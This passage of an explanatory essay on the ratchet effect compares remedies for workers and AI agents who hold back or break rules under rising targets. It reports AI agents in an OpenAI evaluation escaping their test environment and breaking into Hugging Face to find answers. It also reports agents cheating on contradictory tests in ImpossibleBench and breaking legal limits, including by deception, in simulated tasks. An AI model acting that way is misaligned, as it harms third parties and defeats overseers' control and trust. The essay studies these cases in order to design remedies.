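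Hochberg describes a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability without the usual safety filters, using a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up.

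OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Hochberg replies that impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents are all common. OpenAI had chosen the tasks and removed the filters, so it had far more power to prevent the attack than any single agent. The company discovered that the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

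## Ways to learn from performance without discouraging it

OpenAI could have left out the 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, or rewarded its agents for reporting that they couldn't do them. Either step might have made the break-in less likely, but wouldn't help a ministry whose factories hide how much they can make. Holding back and breaking rules need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

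### Fixed terms and slower targets

If a planner fixes a target for five years, agents keep the full reward for any improvement until the term ends. Similarly, a manager at the Canadian tree-planting firm mentioned earlier normally inspects each block of land, sets a rate per tree to suit the terrain, and keeps that rate until the planters have finished the block.

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) describes an experiment in June 2010 in which the manager of a tree-planting firm did not fix the piece rate in advance on two blocks of land. The planters were told that there had been no time to inspect the land, so they would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate on a similar block planted earlier. They were also told that the rate would go up, with back pay, if their average output over the first two or three days fell below the output on that block. Output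 fell by 19 per cent, and the firm raised the rate to 20 cents.

This revision could only raise the planters' pay. So even a planner who promises to ease targets and never raise them gives agents a reason to look weak. Any easing should depend on something other than their output, such as an inspection of the land.

*Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases* (Amouzou Agbe and Shearer, 2022) reports a related experiment in which a firm started planters at an unusually high piece rate and later cut it. The planters held back while the cut was only a threat, but not after it had happened. This suggests that they were holding back to influence the firm's decision and stopped once it was made. It doesn't show that workers accept any cut, because the new rate was still above the usual one.

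The main drawback of a fixed term is that a bad target stays in place. In 2025 a Chinese medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Thirty-one per cent of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. After three months, headquarters halved the target, but it announced the change in a memo that some branches treated only as guidance. Fifteen branches enforced the old target until the end of the year.

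*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of the lower target. Queries fell by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine tenths of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. Branches didn't switch at random, but their sales had followed similar trends before the switch. If the company had promised to keep its first target for a year, every branch would have kept spending time on useless queries.

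A planner who can't commit to a fixed term can adjust targets more slowly. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, cutting the yearly adjustment rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the remaining share of the incentive from 17 to 50 per cent. But the target then lags further behind what the factory can produce. If a new furnace adds 20 tonnes a year to output, the target rises by about 19 tonnes within five years at the higher rate, but only about 8 at the lower one.

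The ministry can reduce this problem by keeping a separate forecast of steel output. It can update the forecast as quickly as the evidence allows and use it to decide how much steel to promise the tractor factory, but it has to resist using it to set the next target. Reducing the adjustment rate slightly may achieve little, since the first bit of ratcheting did the most damage at the Chilean drinks company.

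Slow adjustment can work even for an AI agent that adds up its scores over 30 rounds without discounting, because the job ends before the target fully adjusts. With an adjustment rate of 0.02 per round, an extra unit in the first round keeps about 56 per cent of its value.

### Paying for better methods

Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, has long promised not to cut a piece rate just because a worker earns a lot. But it can set a new rate when the method changes. Under such a rule, workers can work faster without risking a lower rate, but anyone who invents a better method has a reason to keep it secret.

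A planner could instead pay workers to reveal better methods. Suppose a worker at the steel factory, where the bonus is 60 roubles a tonne and the adjustment rate is 0.5, finds a way to make ten more tonnes a year with the same effort. Using the method openly earns 600 roubles in the first year, 300 in the second, 150 in the third, and so on, for a total worth 1,100 roubles today. The worker could also use it secretly to make the usual amount with less effort. If the saved effort is worth 200 roubles a year and nobody ever finds out, secrecy is worth 2,200 roubles today, so the planner has to offer more than that.

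Paying agents for a method is safer than paying them to reveal their ability. A weak agent may take a large payment for high output and then quit, but it can't sell a method it doesn't have. The planner can also have someone else test the method before paying for it. The agent's colleagues may still object, because their targets will rise too.

It is less clear how to pay an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that pay for performance doesn't readily apply to AI agents because they lack the self-interest it relies on, and because their problem is often competence rather than motivation. But an agent whose objective is to earn money can respond to pay. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), linking pay to performance raised clients' average benefit from 0.37 to 0.68 on the simulation's scale, and it helped in every variant tested. This is evidence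 that pay can influence such agents, but it doesn't show that pay would make them reveal hidden methods. If an agent has no such objective, the planner would do better to test copies of it.

### Moving people between posts

Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, asked why Soviet enterprises and the American military regularly moved people out of jobs they had learned to do. They argued that transfers keep a person's output from raising the targets that person will face later, because whoever takes over the post inherits the higher target.

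In Weitzman's 1980 model, with the same adjustment and discount rates as before, a factory director who stays indefinitely keeps 17 per cent of the bonus on an extra tonne. A director who moves every three years keeps 34 per cent in the first year, 55 per cent in the second and all of it in the third. The organisation loses skill with each move, because the new director has to learn how the factory works.

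Transferring directors between posts works when the planner is unsure how productive a post is. It doesn't help if the director is hiding personal ability, unless the planner ignores the director's record when setting targets in the new post. Transfers also make false reporting more attractive, because a departing director keeps the whole bonus for output that was never produced, while the successor has to meet the higher target that results.

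The tree-planting experiment offers some evidence. Planters expected to spend about twice as long on one block as on the other, so they had more to gain from a higher rate on the longer block. Output fell by 15 per cent on the shorter block and, on the longer one, by 30 per cent according to Bellemare and Shearer's introduction or 39.6 per cent according to their results. But eight people worked on the longer block and fifteen on the shorter one. Because the new rate depended on average output, each person on the longer block had nearly twice as much influence on the rate, which could explain part of the difference.

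### Comparing agents

A planner can set each agent's target using other agents' results. Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (1997) that this can weaken or strengthen the ratchet effect, depending on what the agents have in common.

Suppose that, for each of two factories, the planner's uncertainty about capacity and the yearly effect of luck are both 10 tonnes. A planner who doesn't compare the factories gives each one's latest output a weight of 0.5 when estimating its capacity.

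Suppose first that the factories have unrelated capacities but share their luck, such as a mild winter. The second factory's results then help the planner work out how much of the first factory's good year was due to the weather. With luck partly removed, the first factory's output is better evidence of its capacity, so the planner raises the weight it gives that output to two thirds, and the managers have more reason to hold back.

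If the factories instead have identical furnaces but unrelated luck, each factory's output is evidence about both furnaces. The planner gives each output a weight of one third, so the managers have less reason to hold back. With ten such factories, the weight falls to one eleventh.

When factories share the same luck, such as the weather, comparing them also lets the planner remove its effect from this year's bonus. Managers then bear less risk, so the planner can reward output more strongly. The same comparison can therefore improve incentives within a year but damage them across years. Where agents want to look able, as in a contest for promotion, putting more weight on their own output makes them work harder instead.

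A European government agency that helped the long-term unemployed find work compared managers who faced similar economic conditions. It sorted the managers of 354 units into 12 groups for this purpose, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business. In *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (2018), Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues found that where a group's results moved closely together, the agency based new targets more on peers' results and less on the manager's own. Managers in those groups were also less likely to slow down at the end of the year.

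The figures come from a recession and the start of a recovery, and a regional slump usually lasts longer than a mild winter. Like a shared furnace, it affects what a unit can achieve next year, so the result can be consistent with the example of the mild winter even though the units shared outside shocks. The agency didn't assign managers to well-matched groups at random, but many ordinary reasons for slowing down at the end of a year should have affected badly matched groups just as much.

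Supervisors can also make such comparisons informally. *Ratcheting and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, a study of a travel retailer with 376 branches, found that comparison with similar branches was associated with less ratcheting after good results but more after bad ones. Discretion lets supervisors allow for differences between branches, but a manager who can't predict how they will use it can't be sure that a good year won't lead to a higher target.

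Another drawback, according to an article in Strategic Finance, is that managers who help their peers may raise the standard for everyone, including themselves. Poor matching is not a problem when comparing copies of one AI model, since they start with the same ability. But if they all hold back in the same way, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Keeping targets within lawful reach

The simplest protection against rule-breaking is a hard limit on targets. In the fund and wage tasks run by Ling and colleagues, no agent broke a rule while its target stayed at the first, attainable level. A planner could have prevented the impossible wage target by comparing it with the legal minimum wage.

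Such checks matter most where the objective conflicts directly with a legal limit. In the one-off tests, violation rates averaged 35 per cent in the labour market, where agents tried to cut wages subject to a legal minimum, and 46 per cent on a platform, where they tried to raise revenue under a price ceiling. Average rates were much lower in the other three settings. These averages exclude the smallest model and include other violations, such as deception. Limiting targets won't stop every violation, since some models broke rules in the one-off tests, which had no rising target.

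Usually no law states how much an agent can lawfully achieve, so the planner has to estimate it from results. In the invented delivery example, the fastest lawful trip takes 36 minutes and unlawful shortcuts can reduce the time to 31, so the deadline depends on which trips the platform counts.

| Trips counted | How riders behave | Where the deadline settles |
|---|---|---|
| All | Everyone keeps a two-minute margin, with shortcuts if necessary | About 31 minutes |
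| All | One in five does this and the rest obey the law | 35.5 minutes |
| Lawful trips only | One in five uses shortcuts and the rest obey the law | 36 minutes |
| Lawful trips only, plus a two-minute buffer | Lawful riders go as fast as the law allows | 38 minutes |

With a 36-minute deadline, a lawful rider arrives exactly on time, so one slow lift makes the order late. The buffer gives riders some margin without the need for shortcuts. If lawful riders aim to arrive only two minutes early, instead of going as fast as they lawfully can, the deadline stays at its original 40 minutes. Either way, customers wait longer than they would under a deadline that depends on shortcuts.

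Even when the deadline includes a buffer, excluding unlawful trips still matters if some riders take unlawful shortcuts to fit in another order. If one in five riders always finishes in 31 minutes this way and the platform counts every trip, the deadline settles at 37 minutes and lawful riders lose half their margin.

Excluding trips on which riders broke the law can also introduce an error. Suppose one traffic light is red half the time and delays a lawful rider by 90 seconds, so that lawful trips take 35.25 minutes when it is green and 36.75 when it is red. If every rider runs the red light, the only lawful trips left are those when the light was green. The platform will then estimate 35.25 minutes instead of the true lawful average of 36. To correct this, it needs to add back the waiting time that riders skipped.

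Planners can also allow time for following the rules. Meituan's red-light clock adds each wait at a red light to the deadline. In the *EAIR* compensation workflow, checking a customer's payment history used up most of the time allowed. An operator could stop the clock during the check, though agents might then use checks to gain time.

A milder penalty for a near miss gives agents less reason to cheat. The factory managers who faked five tonnes to keep their jobs would have reported honestly if each missing tonne had cost them only 60 roubles. However, a milder penalty also puts less pressure on agents to meet attainable targets.

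Mild penalties don't help much when cheating takes almost no effort. At the medical-device company, employees got a warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of about 2 per cent of average monthly pay after that. Many still padded their totals, perhaps because repeating a query takes seconds. Abolishing fines, as in the Chinese platform agreements of November 2026, also does little for a rider who is one late order away from suspension.

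Agents also need a way to report that they can't meet a target. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave AI agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The researchers had already told agents to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. When they also let agents flag a task for a human and end the run, cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, though these are older models.

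These agents lost nothing by flagging a task, and they had no later target to protect. A factory that is holding back will also report that its target is impossible. The medical-device company lowered its target without examining any queries, because branches said employees found it too demanding. That worked out well, but a planner who always believes such complaints will soon receive more of them. To check complaints, the planner could inspect the work of the people who make them and give an AI agent's task to fresh copies of the agent.

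### Remedies that conflict

Pooling discourages individuals from holding back, but it can also start a race to take shortcuts. A platform with pooled deadlines therefore has a greater need for a buffer and for data that exclude unlawful trips.

Conversation among agents can either weaken or strengthen a remedy. In the envelope experiment, Cardella and Depew found that people in groups held back after talking. The tree planters could talk too, and on the shorter block most of the fall in output came on the second day, after they had time to discuss the offer. Yet *Turning the Ratchet* recommends closer ties and informal communication among employees, because a planner is more likely to keep its promises if everyone will hear about a broken one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the planner has made a promise worth protecting.

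Less precise monitoring makes agents more willing to produce, since the planner learns less from each result, but it also makes false reports harder to detect. Suppose a factory overstates its output by five tonnes every year and the planner knows its true average output. If luck moves output by 10 tonnes a year, the planner needs about 16 years of reports before the average excess reaches two standard errors, and 144 years if luck moves it by 30 tonnes.

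A planner can partly avoid this conflict by having auditors verify what a factory made without estimating how much more it could have made. The auditors can check precisely whether the reported steel exists and was made safely, then give the officials who set targets only the audit result and a rough measure of output. They would have to withhold evidence of spare capacity, such as idle furnaces, which a ministry short of steel may find hard to accept.

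Competition for agents can also discourage them from holding back, if rivals can see their work and bid for it. The table compares the remedies a planner can introduce alone. Entries marked T are supported only by theory.

| Remedy | Human workers | AI agents with memory | AI agents without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Tree planters produced more under a fixed rate | T: works if the agent can check the promise | T: unnecessary between tasks |
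| Slower adjustment | Sales rose at the Chilean company when ratcheting fell | T: works if the job ends before the target catches up | T: unnecessary between tasks |
| Payment for methods | T: must be worth more than secrecy | T: must count towards the agent's objective | T: testing copies is simpler |
| Transfers | Weak support from the shorter tree-planting block | T: clearing memory may work but loses skill | T: each task is already a fresh start |
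| Relative targets | Less slowing down in well-matched groups | T: copies are close peers but may all hold back | T: useful mainly for measuring ability |
| Limit on targets | T: requires an estimate of what is lawful | No violations at the first target level in two tasks | Incomplete: some models broke rules in one-off tasks |
| Time for compliance | Early reports from Suzhou, without a control group | T: removes the time saved by skipping checks | T: same benefit within a task |
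| Excluding rule-breaking output | T: depends on detection and on correcting for easy trips | T: keeps false results out of later targets | T: imperfect detection in training may favour hidden cheating |
| Milder penalties | Fewer false claims under a fixed rate per word than under a target bonus | T: helps if the agent's objective includes the penalty | T: same condition within a task |
| Reporting channel | Complaints led one company to halve a target that staff were gaming | T: agents may also use it to keep targets low | Much less cheating by GPT-5 and o3, with a smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
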